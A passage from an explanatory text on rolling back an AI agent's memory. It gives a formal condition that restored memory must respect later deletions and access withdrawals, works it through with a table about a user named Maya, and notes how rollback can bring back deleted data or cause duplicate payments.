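The steps that Su and colleagues give for restoring a version do not include a check for later deletions. Restoring Monday's memory to remove the false bank details would therefore bring back the diagnosis that Maya deleted on Tuesday, as in the earlier backup example. VMG rules this out with the condition

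L(rollback(M_t, t₀)) = P_t(L(M_t₀))

Here M_t is the memory now, M_t₀ is the memory at the earlier time t₀, and L selects the part of a memory that the agent can use. P_t applies all current deletions and access rules. The restored memory must therefore be Monday's memory without anything that Maya has since deleted or made private:

| Information | In Monday's memory? | What happened later | In the restored memory? |
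|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for mornings | Yes | Nothing | Yes |
| Migraine diagnosis | Yes | Maya deleted it on Tuesday | No |
| False bank details | No | They entered the memory on Wednesday | No |
| Bookkeeper's access to the rate | Yes | Maya withdrew it on Thursday | No |
| A client's new deadline | No | The agent saved it on Thursday | No, so someone must add it again |

The content-free log can help the software apply P_t because it lists deleted entries by number. The software must also follow the provenance links in Monday's copy to find summaries that mention the diagnosis. The log should not be restored to Monday's version, because that would erase the evidence of both the fraud and Maya's deletion.

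Anthropic's memory stores have no command for restoring an earlier version of a document, so a developer retrieves the old version and writes its content back, which creates a new version. This could also bring back the diagnosis, unless someone had redacted the old version when Maya deleted the entry.

According to Su and colleagues, Google's Memory Bank also restores individual entries. Restoring only the affected entry would preserve Thursday's deadline but would not correct other memories derived from the false bank details.

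A rollback cannot reverse actions outside the memory, and it can cause new mistakes. If the agent paid a legitimate invoice on Thursday and its memory is then restored to Monday's version, the memory will contain no record of the payment, and the agent might pay again. After any rollback, the software should check the action log before it allows another payment.
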